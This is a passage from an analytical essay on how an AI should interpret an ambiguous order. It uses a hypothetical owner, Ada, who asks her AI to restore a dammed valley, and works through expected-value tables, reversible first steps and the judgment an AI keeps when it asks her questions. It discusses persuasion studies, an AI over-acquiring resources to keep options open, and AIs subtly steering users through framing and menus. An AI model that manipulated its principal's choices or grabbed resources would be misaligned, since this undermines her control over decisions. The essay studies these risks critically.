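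One might worry that a machine that learns at every finite level just adds another level on top. Demski answers with an analogy from mathematics, which has two kinds of infinite number. Ordinals give positions in a sequence. After all the finite positions comes ω, and after that comes ω + 1, which is a later position. Cardinals give the sizes of collections, and an infinite collection of size ℵ₀ doesn't get any bigger when it gains a member:

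ℵ₀ + 1 = ℵ₀

He wants the second kind of learner, which already oversees how it learns, so a further question about its learning adds nothing new. The analogy describes a goal, not a method, and he leaves the exact form of the hierarchy to more specific proposals.

A commenter called Bunthut objected that such a learner would still be a formal system with assumptions it couldn't revise. If it could revise everything, Bunthut argued, it would have no rational constraints, only physical ones.

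Demski replied that a programmable computer also has a rigid structure, but one that assumes very little about the programs it will run. He contrasted the computer with Solomonoff induction, an idealized method of prediction that considers every program that could have produced the data and gives more weight to shorter ones. That method can learn a huge variety of patterns, but it can't learn that Bayes' rule is the wrong way to evaluate the programs. Demski wanted something between the two, a fixed learning system that could learn any way of selecting hypotheses.

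So Bunthut was right that something stays fixed, and the companion post agrees that "We can't avoid all assumptions". But the fixed part needn't include an opinion about how to interpret Ada, which is better than a default she can never fully escape. The drawback is that more depends on teaching. Her corrections are themselves behaviour, and Armstrong and Mindermann showed that behaviour fits many combinations of wishes and errors. Demski acknowledges a version of this problem, writing that such results make it plausible that the difficulty returns one level up.

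He also says people can stop giving the machine explicit feedback once its uncertainty about how they want to reason is close enough to their own. This depends on how much the machine has learned, so it might happen after Ada has answered questions at only two or three levels. But Ada has only a vague idea of what she meant by "properly", so an AI that matched her uncertainty would have an equally vague idea, and it would still have to act on Monday.

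### One act for three readings

Suppose Ada now knows about the dam and the town, and orders the AI to take the dam down anyway. To use invented figures, the AI has a credence of 0.5 that it should follow her present wish, 0.3 that it should follow what she would want if fully informed, and 0.2 that it should follow what she would want after long reflection. Assume for now that acts can be scored on a common scale under all three readings, with doing nothing scored at 0.

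Removing the dam scores 10 on Ada's present wish and −20 on her informed wish, because the informed Ada would be horrified by what it did to the town. It scores 2 on her reflective wish, because the reflective Ada would be glad to have the river back but would have wanted it restored more slowly.

The AI could also begin with a smaller stage. It could pay the electricity company to keep the lake two metres lower for a year, which would uncover the highest of the old meadows, and pay the developer to put off draining the meadow next door. At the end of the year the lake could rise again and the developer could go ahead.

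| Act | Present wish (0.5) | Fully informed (0.3) | After long reflection (0.2) | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the dam now | 10 | −20 | 2 | −0.6 |
| Reversible first stage | 4 | 3 | 2 | 3.3 |

The weighted averages are:

0.5 × 10 + 0.3 × (−20) + 0.2 × 2 = −0.6

0.5 × 4 + 0.3 × 3 + 0.2 × 2 = 3.3

The first stage is the better option by a comfortable margin. If the credence in the reflective reading stays at 0.2, removing the dam would be better only if the AI's credence in her present wish were above about 0.63.

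The first stage has a positive score in every column, so it is better than doing nothing whatever the AI's credences are, and the AI can begin it without choosing a procedure. Judged by the commander's present wish, removing the dam at once is better, scoring 10 to the first stage's 4. But the dam can still be removed next year after the first stage, so if her present wish turns out to be the right guide, she has lost a year and some money.

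In *Combining reward information from multiple sources*, Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021) study an AI in much the same position. In their example, Alice says she wants avocado toast but nearly always eats cake. One method of learning her preferences confidently infers that she wants toast and another that she wants cake, so at least one is wrong. They recommend that the AI become more uncertain about what she wants, and act in ways that keep it able to serve her once it knows more. It can't put off all action until then, because a household robot would be little use if it had to learn how its owner likes the walls painted before it would bake a cake.

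They measure what an act would destroy roughly as follows. For each reading, take the best result the AI could still reach if it did nothing for the moment, and subtract the best it could still reach after the act. Count only the losses, and average them over the readings. Suppose that every version of Ada could still get a result worth 10 if the AI did nothing this week. Removing the dam costs her present wish nothing, but it takes the informed Ada from 10 to −20 and the reflective one from 10 to 2:

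0.3 × 30 + 0.2 × 8 = 10.6

The first stage causes no loss by this measure, provided that it rules out no options. When the AI picks its next act, it subtracts a multiple of the loss from each act's score, and somebody has to choose that multiple. The AI doesn't apply this penalty when it makes plans, so it can order engineering drawings for removing the dam and start talks with the company, then pause before demolition starts.

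A trial year may also teach Ada something about her own wishes. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) models a person who doesn't yet know what she likes and finds out by trying things, as if pulling the levers of several slot machines. A robot that helps her sees which levers she pulls but not what she gets from them. The paper found that people who do better on their own don't always do better with help, because the robot's help also depends on how much it can learn from their choices about what they have experienced. If Ada walks on the uncovered meadow and finds it disappointing, she should tell the AI, because if she only asks for something else, it has to guess why.

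### How often such an act exists

The first stage was easy to invent, but real cases may not have one. Krasheninnikov and colleagues expect it to be uncommon for two inferred sets of preferences to lead to exactly the same behaviour, though they give no count and tested their own method only in a toy environment. Partial agreement is easier to imagine. If both sets of preferences have the robot use soap when it washes the dishes, it needn't ask about soap. The first stage also only has to be acceptable on every reading, so the readings needn't lead to identical behaviour.

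Agreement is probably least common in the cases where Ada most needs it. *Arguments for moral indefinability* points out that principles which work on familiar problems may give useless or inconsistent answers to very new ones, such as problems with much larger effects or more extreme trade-offs. The readings of an order for groceries nearly always agree, but for the valley, the AI might find that every act big enough to please one version of Ada would appal another.

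The three readings can also agree and be wrong. If the AI wrongly believes that the old meadows have no pollution in them, it will carry that belief into every reading, and all three will recommend uncovering the meadows. Krasheninnikov and colleagues note that relying on agreement between two sources makes an AI more useful but protects it less when both are wrong about the same thing.

When the readings differ on something small, the AI can often just describe the options. In another of their examples, an assistant booking a flight for Alice finds four, ranging from a nine-hour flight for $1 to a one-hour flight for $9. She has asked for the shortest, but she usually takes cheaper ones. The assistant should check with her before booking, and it can do this by asking which flight she wants, without asking whether her words or her habits have more authority.

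### When there is no way back

Now suppose Ada is travelling and can't be reached, and two offers expire tonight. In act A, the AI buys the right to remove the dam, which the electricity company is selling. In act B, it buys the meadow next door, which the developer will otherwise drain tomorrow. She can afford only one, and neither seller will take the purchase back.

| Act | Present wish | Fully informed | After long reflection | Expected score at 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | Expected score at 0.3, 0.5, 0.2 |
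|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: buy the right to remove the dam | 10 | −5 | 2 | 3.9 | 0.9 |
| B: buy the meadow | −5 | 10 | 2 | 0.9 | 3.9 |

With the original credences, A wins by 3.9 to 0.9. If the AI swaps the first two credences, B wins by the same margin, even though the valley and every version of Ada's wishes are unchanged. The difference between the two scores is 15 times the difference between the two credences, so A wins whenever the AI is even slightly more confident in her present wish than in her informed one. With credences of 0.41 and 0.39, it would still buy the right to remove the dam. The AI could set aside its doubt about procedures in the first example, but here that doubt decides the choice, and Ada hasn't said what the credences should be.

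No act in this example is good on every reading. An AI that always avoided the worst possible result would do nothing, which scores 0 in every column, and both chances would be gone in the morning. It would never score −5, but it would give up an expected score of 3.9. The AI would need a reason to prefer caution to averaging the scores, and Tarsney's hierarchy of norms was about this sort of disagreement.

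The result also depends on the common scale. Suppose the credences are again 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, but the informed Ada cares twice as much about the outcome as in the table, so her scores are −10 and 20. The expected score of A falls to 2.4, that of B rises to 3.9, and the AI buys the meadow. Multiplying her scores by anything above 5/3 reverses the order. To rule that out, the AI would have to know how strongly one version of Ada cares compared with another, and the versions can't compare themselves directly.

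Researchers who work with several moral theories have the same difficulty. *Accounting for Context* (2026) notes that different theories attach different moral stakes to the same acts. Sometimes one of the theories doesn't use numbers at all. In an example from *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (2025), an agent can steal insulin or wait. A utilitarian theory gives stealing the best score, while an absolute theory favours waiting without assigning a number, and no policy is best under both. Ada might conclude after long reflection that nobody may evict the townspeople under any circumstances. If the AI records an eviction as −20, that implies a sufficiently beautiful river would justify it.

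That formalism lets people rank the theories, so that a higher one takes priority over a lower one whatever the numbers. This removes the need for a common scale, but it requires a ranking, and theories of equal rank need another method to decide between them. If Ada's AI ranked her present wish first, her informed wishes would matter only when the options satisfied her present wish equally well.

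The first stage doesn't have this problem, because the AI only has to check whether an act is better than nothing on every reading. Multiplying the informed Ada's scores by 2, 5/3 or 1,000 leaves a 3 positive, so the AI doesn't need a common scale.

### The price of waiting

Ada is in her seventies, and a river that comes back when she is 95 is not worth much to her. Repeated trial years could also amount to a decision. If the AI renews the arrangement with the electricity company twenty times, she will have had twenty years of a slightly lower lake, even though each renewal was reversible.

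*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues) defines a measure of this kind of loss, called *assistance regret*. In the paper's setting, a person knows something that her assistant doesn't, and the assistant sees only her actions. Assistance regret is the gap between what the two achieve over time and what they would have achieved with the best joint plan in hindsight. The measure assumes that both work towards one reward function, but Ada's AI has at least three candidates. A year's delay might be a serious loss judged by her present wish and a gain judged by the reflective reading.

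An AI that asks for help needn't lose much in the long run. *Asking for Help Enables Safety Guarantees Without Sacrificing Effectiveness* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and Russell, 2025) proves that, in its setting, any algorithm that avoids irreparable errors by asking for help also earns high reward, even when some losses are irreversible. The algorithm's average shortfall per step shrinks towards zero the longer it runs. This is encouraging for an AI that will work for Ada for decades. It is less so for the valley, because she can restore it only once and the AI doesn't know how to interpret her answers when it asks for help.

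*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) models an assistant that has to act without knowing anything about what the human wants until a random moment, when the human communicates all of it in a single turn. The paper acknowledges that this is simplistic but says it captures many real situations. Waiting makes sense if a complete answer is coming, but Ada's AI can't count on one because her next answer may raise another question.

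An AI can also go too far in keeping options open, as Harms feared with the grocery agent. An AI that cared only about its options might spend the year buying up the district. A limit on what the AI may acquire would help, but if Ada had set it too low, the AI couldn't have bought time from the developer.

Doing nothing isn't neutral either. *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future*, an essay about AI and humanity's long-term prospects, argues against settling the future according to anyone's current values, but also against standing by while the world is destroyed. It recommends protecting the situation, then handing the larger question back to a process that allows for moral growth. Paying the developer to wait is a small version of this. But the AI has to decide what is worth protecting, and its budget is limited. If it protects the meadow, it may have no money left for an old mill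 that another version of Ada would have cared about more.

### If Ada changes or dies

Ada may change her mind during the trial year, partly because of the trial. Demski's later post *Complete feedback* proposes that an AI accept all the feedback its trainer has already given, but not necessarily trust the feedback it expects to get in future. In particular, its trainers should teach it not to trust feedback it would get by manipulating somebody. If the AI predicts that a slideshow of old photographs would make Ada order the dam's removal, that prediction doesn't justify starting the removal. But if it expects her to lose interest in the river after an honest look at the meadow, it has better reason to take that into account now, perhaps by spending less on drawings.

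The difference depends on what Demski calls the legitimacy of feedback, and he says much depends in turn on the trainer's ability to teach it. For Ada's AI, this is the earlier problem of telling honest persuasion from manipulation. The first stage at least makes errors about it less harmful, because the AI can wait to see whether her new view lasts before doing anything permanent.

Ada's death would be harder to deal with. She could give no more answers to update the AI's credences, though it could still simulate what she would have wanted after ten years in the cabin and run the calculations above exactly as before. But no one could reject the result, whereas Ada, while alive, would probably complain about a reading that badly misrepresented her.

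Ada's death would also weaken the case for lowering the lake as a first stage, which was attractive because she could have the water back if she disliked the result. The lake could still rise after she died, but someone else would need the right to order it. If nobody had that right, the AI would have to decide at the end of the year whether to let the water rise, renew the arrangement or go further, and each option would leave the valley in a state that no living commander had chosen.

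The AI can prepare for this while she is well by asking her who should decide about the valley if she can't. That isn't a procedural question, and she could answer it with just her sister's name. Her sister would then have to say what she wanted done, and the AI would have to work out how to interpret her answer.

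## Where does the AI's own judgment come back in?

Whether Ada or her sister answers for the valley, the AI makes decisions before and after the answer that nobody has told it how to make. Its *residual judgment* is the set of choices still left to it after it has asked and the commander has answered, and even a short exchange leaves several.

### One question and one answer

On the day of the original order, Ada is at home, rested, with an hour to spare, and has just asked the AI to restore the valley where she grew up. The AI calls her at ten in the morning and explains that an electricity company has dammed the river and that removing the dam would force 2,000 people to leave their homes. It asks whether it should do what she said, what she had in mind, or what she would want if she knew all the facts. Ada thinks for a minute and says, "What I'd want if I knew more, within reason." The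 AI takes her to mean that it should correct her factual mistakes without turning her into somebody else, so it buys the meadow next door.

Most people would say that the AI asked a sensible question and followed the answer. But it also made at least six choices that Ada didn't:

1. When to ask. The AI rang in the morning. In the evening, with the photographs out, Ada might have told it to do what she said.
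2. Which procedures to offer. It left out long reflection, because ten years in an imaginary cabin is hard to explain over the phone. Ada couldn't choose what she hadn't heard of.
3. How to describe the outcomes. If the district has 100,000 people, the AI could have said, just as truthfully, that 98 per cent of them would stay where they were.
4. How to read the reply. "Within reason" might limit how far the AI idealizes her, how much it spends, or how strange the result may be.
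5. What credences to assign. The AI was perhaps 80 per cent confident that it had understood her. It also had to decide how much her informed wishes should count against her present ones.
6. When to stop. It could have asked what "within reason" covered, but it bought the meadow instead.

An AI built to Harms's or Herd's design would face the same choices whenever it checked an order with the commander. Published defaults give general rules for some of these choices, such as asking when an order is genuinely ambiguous, but the AI would still have to decide how those rules apply to the valley.

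### Two AIs with the same answer

Some of these choices depend on facts. If Ada had a particular limit in mind when she said "within reason", the AI can be right or wrong about it, and knowing her better would help. Other choices depend on values. When the informed Ada and the present Ada want different things, even perfect knowledge of both would not settle which one the AI should follow.

Most of the six choices mix the two, but we can separate them by imagining two AIs with the same information about Ada and the valley, and the same skill at predicting people. Both would obey any clear order from her. But one, the river AI, cares a little about free-flowing rivers, while the other, the town AI, cares a little about settled communities. If both hear the same answer from Ada and could then act differently without either misunderstanding her or getting a fact wrong, she has left a choice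 about value to the AI.

| Choice | What both AIs can work out | Where they can still differ |
|---|---|---|
| When to ask | What she tends to say at each hour | Which hour's answer should count |
| Which procedures to offer | Where each one leads, and whether she would understand it | Which ones to leave out when she has time for three |
| How to describe outcomes | Which descriptions are true, and how she would react to each | Which reaction is the fair one to aim for |
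| How to read the reply | What she probably had in mind | What counts as reasonable, if she had nothing definite in mind |
| What credences to assign | How likely it is that she meant each procedure | How much each version of her should count |
| When to stop | How likely another answer is to change the act | How bad a mistake would be, and for whom |

Deciding when to stop fails the test as clearly as the other five decisions, though it looks the most technical. Suppose both AIs think there is a 10 per cent chance that one more question would prevent a mistake that harms the town. A question uses up some of Ada's patience, which both score as a loss of 1. The river AI scores the harm to the town at 5, so the question is worth 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 to it, and it stops. The town AI scores the harm at 20, so the question is worth 2 to it, and it asks, even though the two AIs agree about every probability.

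Reading the reply comes closest to a matter of fact. But the AI still needs assumptions about which of Ada's habits are errors, as Armstrong and Mindermann showed, and those assumptions are partly about value.

The test is whether two AIs *could* differ, so comparing two products isn't enough to run it. If every developer had trained its AI to care a little about rivers, all the products would agree, but the choice would still be one about value. Building an AI with no feelings about rivers or towns wouldn't help either. It would still have to leave something off the menu, and whatever rule it used to decide what to omit would have the same effect as a preference.

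For many orders, such as a request for a train timetable, the third column is empty.

### "You decide"

Ada can leave the whole column to the AI by answering "you decide". The river AI and the town AI might then give her quite different valleys, even though both had obeyed her.

If Ada only meant that the AI should choose as she would have, the two AIs have less room to differ, because they are predicting the same person's choice from the same information. Telling someone "you decide" also normally has limits. Someone who lets a friend decide where to eat hasn't agreed to fly to Paris for dinner, and an AI that evicted a town because Ada said "you decide" would probably have misunderstood her.

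"You decide" leaves the AI the most freedom, and every other answer leaves it less or none. "Plant two hundred birches along the south shore on Monday" leaves the river AI and the town AI hardly anything to disagree about. "Whatever I'd want if I had thought it through properly" sounds much more like an instruction than "you decide", but the word "properly" leaves the AI nearly as free.

A commander who can't understand her options can also end up at "you decide" without saying it. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Conitzer imagines humans who loyally serve ants. In one scenario, the humans may only do things that ants can recognize, such as steering an infected ant away from its colony. They may not use a fungicide, which is too far beyond the ants' understanding, and many colonies collapse. In another, a council of humans has given up asking the ants and tries to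 work out what the ants would want if they understood what humans understand. After some controversy, the council concludes that the ants would probably like to travel at close to the speed of light so they could watch other colonies develop faster.

Conitzer isn't sure that such a question has a meaningful answer, since ants that could understand these options would be different creatures. He adds that if the council decided simply to maximize the ants' pleasure minus their pain, that would reflect the council's view of what is good for ants more than what the ants want.

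Ada is much better placed than an ant, since she knows what a dam is. Conitzer considers the possibility that AI will be only somewhat more capable than people, who could then still contribute usefully to decisions if they had a lot of help. But some options for the valley might take a month to explain, and Ada has an hour. If the AI leaves them out, she loses whatever they offer. If it compares them to things she knows, it has to choose the comparison, and describing an unfamiliar scheme as "like a nature reserve" already makes much of the decision for her.

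### How asking changes the answer

The AI's timing, menu and wording matter more if Ada doesn't already have a settled view about procedures. *Constructive Alignment* reviews decades of research which found that people often form their preferences while being asked about them. In experiments by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, people viewed a medical treatment more favourably when they heard about survival than when they heard about mortality, though the probabilities were identical. People's stated preferences also depend on the order of the questions, and on whether they have to choose between options, rate them or price them. After making a choice, people often come to value the chosen option more, especially when their initial preference was weak or uncertain. Ada had no view about idealization procedures before ten o'clock this morning, so she is probably easy to influence, and she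 may grow attached to whatever answer she gives.

An AI that tries to influence people can be very effective. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a preprint that first appeared in June, covers four experiments with 6,923 people and almost 19,000 conversations. In the first, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with an AI or a human persuader for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters had picked the issues themselves, prepared for about eight hours on average and could win up to £1,000. They moved people 8.3 points further than a chat about a neutral topic did, and the AI moved people 4.6 points further than the debaters did.

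The AI's advantage seems to have come from how much information it supplied. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation, down from about 37, and only tied with debaters who had since been coached. Across all conditions, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and people mostly couldn't tell which claims were false.

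Persuasion changed donations as well as opinions. In the last experiment, each person could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, professional canvassers raised the average gift by about 7 pence, and the AI raised it by about 21 pence.

### When the AI isn't trying to persuade

Those AIs were instructed to argue one side well, so the figures are a poor guide to what happens when an AI asks Ada a question only to learn her answer. The apparent mechanism, giving people a lot of facts quickly, is more relevant because an AI that wants Ada to choose well will do the same. Its choice of facts may sway her, as with the school and the trout.

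Three other experiments are closer to the conversation with Ada. In *Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026), 200 Americans wrote advice for strangers whose dilemmas set personal interests against other people's. Before one of these tasks, three quarters of them talked for up to ten minutes with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. The models had instructions to act as a "thinking partner" without promoting any values or recommending anything. The rest read a fixed AI-written summary of the considerations. Afterwards, everyone filled in a questionnaire about their own values. The people who had talked to a model gave personal interests more priority relative to social ones than the readers did, by 0.31 to 0.43 points on a six-point scale. The difference had disappeared by the next task, which involved no AI.

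The effect is modest, and extra time to think may explain part of it, because the conversations took longer than the reading. Rahman and colleagues also didn't score which course of action people recommended. Even so, models told to stay out of the decision seem to have changed what people cared about while they were making it.

In *The AI's Poker Face*, Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026) asked 616 people in Britain whether feminism had gone too far or not far enough, on an 11-point scale. Some then discussed it aloud with GPT-4o for about ten minutes, while a control group only recorded their own views. When the model had no instructions to take a side, it still shifted people 0.37 points towards "not far enough". The study tested only one model, since retired, on one topic, and good arguments for one answer may be easier to find.

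In the third experiment, reported in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) told people they might win £97 and asked how much of it they would give to a malaria charity. People who first discussed this with ChatGPT gave £25.80 on average, those who discussed it with another person gave £28.30, and those who got no advice gave £30.40. The differences weren't statistically significant, although people found the AI much more convincing than the human advisers. When the researchers asked the model directly how to split the money, it gave all £97 to charity all 20 times. In conversation, when it suggested a donation at all, it suggested about £37, nearly the same as human advisers did. It had apparently adapted to the person it was talking to.

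So an AI that asks neutrally probably influences people much less than one that argues, and sometimes has no measurable effect. But none of these experiments asked people how they wanted an AI to idealize them. Most people have some idea of how much money they would give away, whereas Ada formed her opinion about cabins and rented rooms within the last hour. If she is nearly undecided, even a small influence could also change the outcome. If she favours the cabin at 51 out of 100, a shift of two points changes which procedure the AI uses, and therefore what happens to the dam.

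The effect fades, which is somewhat reassuring if the AI doesn't act right away. In Hackenburg's experiments on attitudes, only 1.9 points of the AI's 12.9-point effect remained after five to ten months, and Rahman's shift disappeared within a single session. But Ada answers during the conversation, when any influence is strongest, and the AI may buy the meadow that afternoon.

The AI could also misread her answer because it is so abstract. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, compared what 1,396 people said they valued in AI responses with how they rated 29,347 actual responses. People who cared about a quality tended to prefer models that other people saw as having it, but they didn't prefer responses that scored higher on measurable textual proxies for it. By analogy, if Ada says she wants to think calmly, the AI would do better to ask what her friends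 would call calm than to count her interruptions.

### Does obedience amount to having her values?

Some people conclude that perfect instruction-following and perfect value alignment are the same thing, so obedience was never a real alternative to giving the AI the right values. They argue that people want an AI to do what they mean, not follow their words blindly, and what Ada means depends on what she values. On this view, an AI that understood her values perfectly and always acted on them would behave as if they were its own. It would even stop when she told it to, since every order she gives carries the unspoken condition that the AI should stop if she says so.

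The argument assumes there is one set of values for the AI to understand. But if a man keeps trying to give up smoking and keeps failing, either the smoking or the attempts to stop could be the mistake, and an AI can't act on both interpretations. A *perfect* understanding of him would arguably include how he wants the AI to handle such conflicts, but he may have no view about that, and if he has one, the regress starts again.

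The amount of initiative an AI takes matters too. Two AIs might understand their commander's values equally well, but when she tells them to fetch coffee, one brings a cup and the other rearranges her life so that she sleeps better and no longer wants coffee.

Assuming that the AI understands Ada perfectly also hides a practical difference between acting on her values and following her orders. Suppose the AI is right about 99 of the 100 things she cares about. If it acts on her values without waiting for orders, the error affects everything it does that involves the hundredth thing. If it follows orders, the error matters only where an order leaves room for the AI's judgment, and Ada can add a sentence to the order when she notices the mistake.

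Still, the argument is correct about vague orders. The AI needs to know very little about Ada's values to plant two hundred birches on Monday, but it needs to know a lot about them to restore a valley. If she says "you decide" and means "choose as I would", obeying her is acting on her values. Obedience therefore gradually becomes value alignment as orders leave more open.

The opposing view is that such discretion is normal. Any competent human agent, such as Bell, chooses when to ring his client, what to mention and how to put it. He has his own opinions about rivers, but clients manage because his discretion is limited and they can correct him. Human persuaders also shifted people's views in Hackenburg's experiments, so asking Ada through a person wouldn't remove the problem.

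This is a good answer for the AI's choices about Ada's orders, which she can correct fairly well because she can see the mistakes. If the AI misreads her and plants oaks, she will notice the oaks. But she is in a poor position to correct its choices about what she gets to hear. If it never mentions long reflection, she won't be able to tell from the valley that an option was missing. Her impression of the conversation won't help much either. People in Frantzi's experiment found the model about equally persuasive whether or not it had a side to argue, although its actual effect differed. In Maier's, people rated advisers who agreed with them as less manipulative.

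The comparison with Bell also leaves out scale. If thousands of clients hire thousands of Bells, the Bells' slants will partly cancel out, but clients who all use the same AI get the same slant, and no single client would see anything unusual.

### Menus, explainers and commitments

Developers could take some of these choices away from the AI by writing one neutral menu for all commanders, with a fixed list of procedures and descriptions. The menu could describe every outcome both ways, by the 2,000 people who move and by the 98,000 who stay, in random order. Fixed text seems to influence people less than conversation. Readers in Rahman's experiment shifted about a third as much as people who talked to a model, and in a different direction. Rahman and colleagues also cite work by Sterling Williams-Ceci and others, in which biased interactive writing assistants changed people's attitudes more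 than the same suggestions shown as static text. Warning people about the bias didn't help.

A menu written for everybody can't mention Ada's valley, however, so something has to explain what each procedure would do there. Keeping that explanation short would limit the AI's influence, but it might also teach her less. When Hackenburg and colleagues slowed their AI down and shortened its messages, people reported learning less from it. Whoever writes the menu chooses the procedures on it, but the AI still decides when to present it, which local facts to add, how to interpret the reply, what credences to assign and when to stop.

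The AI could at least test how firm Ada's view is by showing her the menu twice, with the options in a different order each time. If she picks the cabin both times, the order probably didn't decide her choice. If she picks whichever option comes first, the AI has learned that she has no settled preference, and must decide what to do about that.

Another remedy is to have several AIs explain the options independently, which works if their slants differ. But in Rahman's experiment, models from three companies all pushed people in nearly the same direction, by 0.43, 0.38 and 0.31 points. If such effects average, consulting all three would still push Ada by about 0.37 points, slightly more than Gemini alone would.

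Giving the explainers opposite sides to argue seems better, but the sides may not be evenly matched. Frantzi's model shifted people 0.96 points when it was assigned to argue that feminism had not gone far enough, but only 0.38 points when it was assigned to argue that feminism had gone too far. It dealt with the stated reasons of 83 per cent of the people who disagreed with it in the first case, but only 24 per cent in the second. An AI might be just as uneven in arguing for the cabin and for the rented room, and Ada couldn't easily tell whether one side had a weaker case or a weaker advocate. A human explainer, such as her sister or somebody from the town, would add a slant that the AIs don't share. Somebody would still have to choose the explainers and the order in which they speak. Unless Ada does this, an AI will have to, as well as interpret what she says at the end.

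Advance commitments deal with timing. Ada could write down her answer before the AI explains anything, hear the explanation, and answer again a week later, with nothing irreversible happening in between. Rahman and colleagues suggest measures of this kind for systems that ask people about their values, and the effect they found faded quickly, which is a reason to expect a week to help. Developers could also commit in advance by publishing a rule for when the AI asks, what credences it starts from and when it stops. The AI then couldn't adjust these case by case to get an outcome it preferred. The river AI and the town AI would act alike on three of the six choices, although those choices would now reflect the values of whoever wrote the rule.

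But the two written answers may disagree. If Ada chose the cabin before the AI's explanation and the rented room a week after it, she may have learned something about the town, or a slant in the explanation may still have been influencing her. The AI now has to judge which of these happened.
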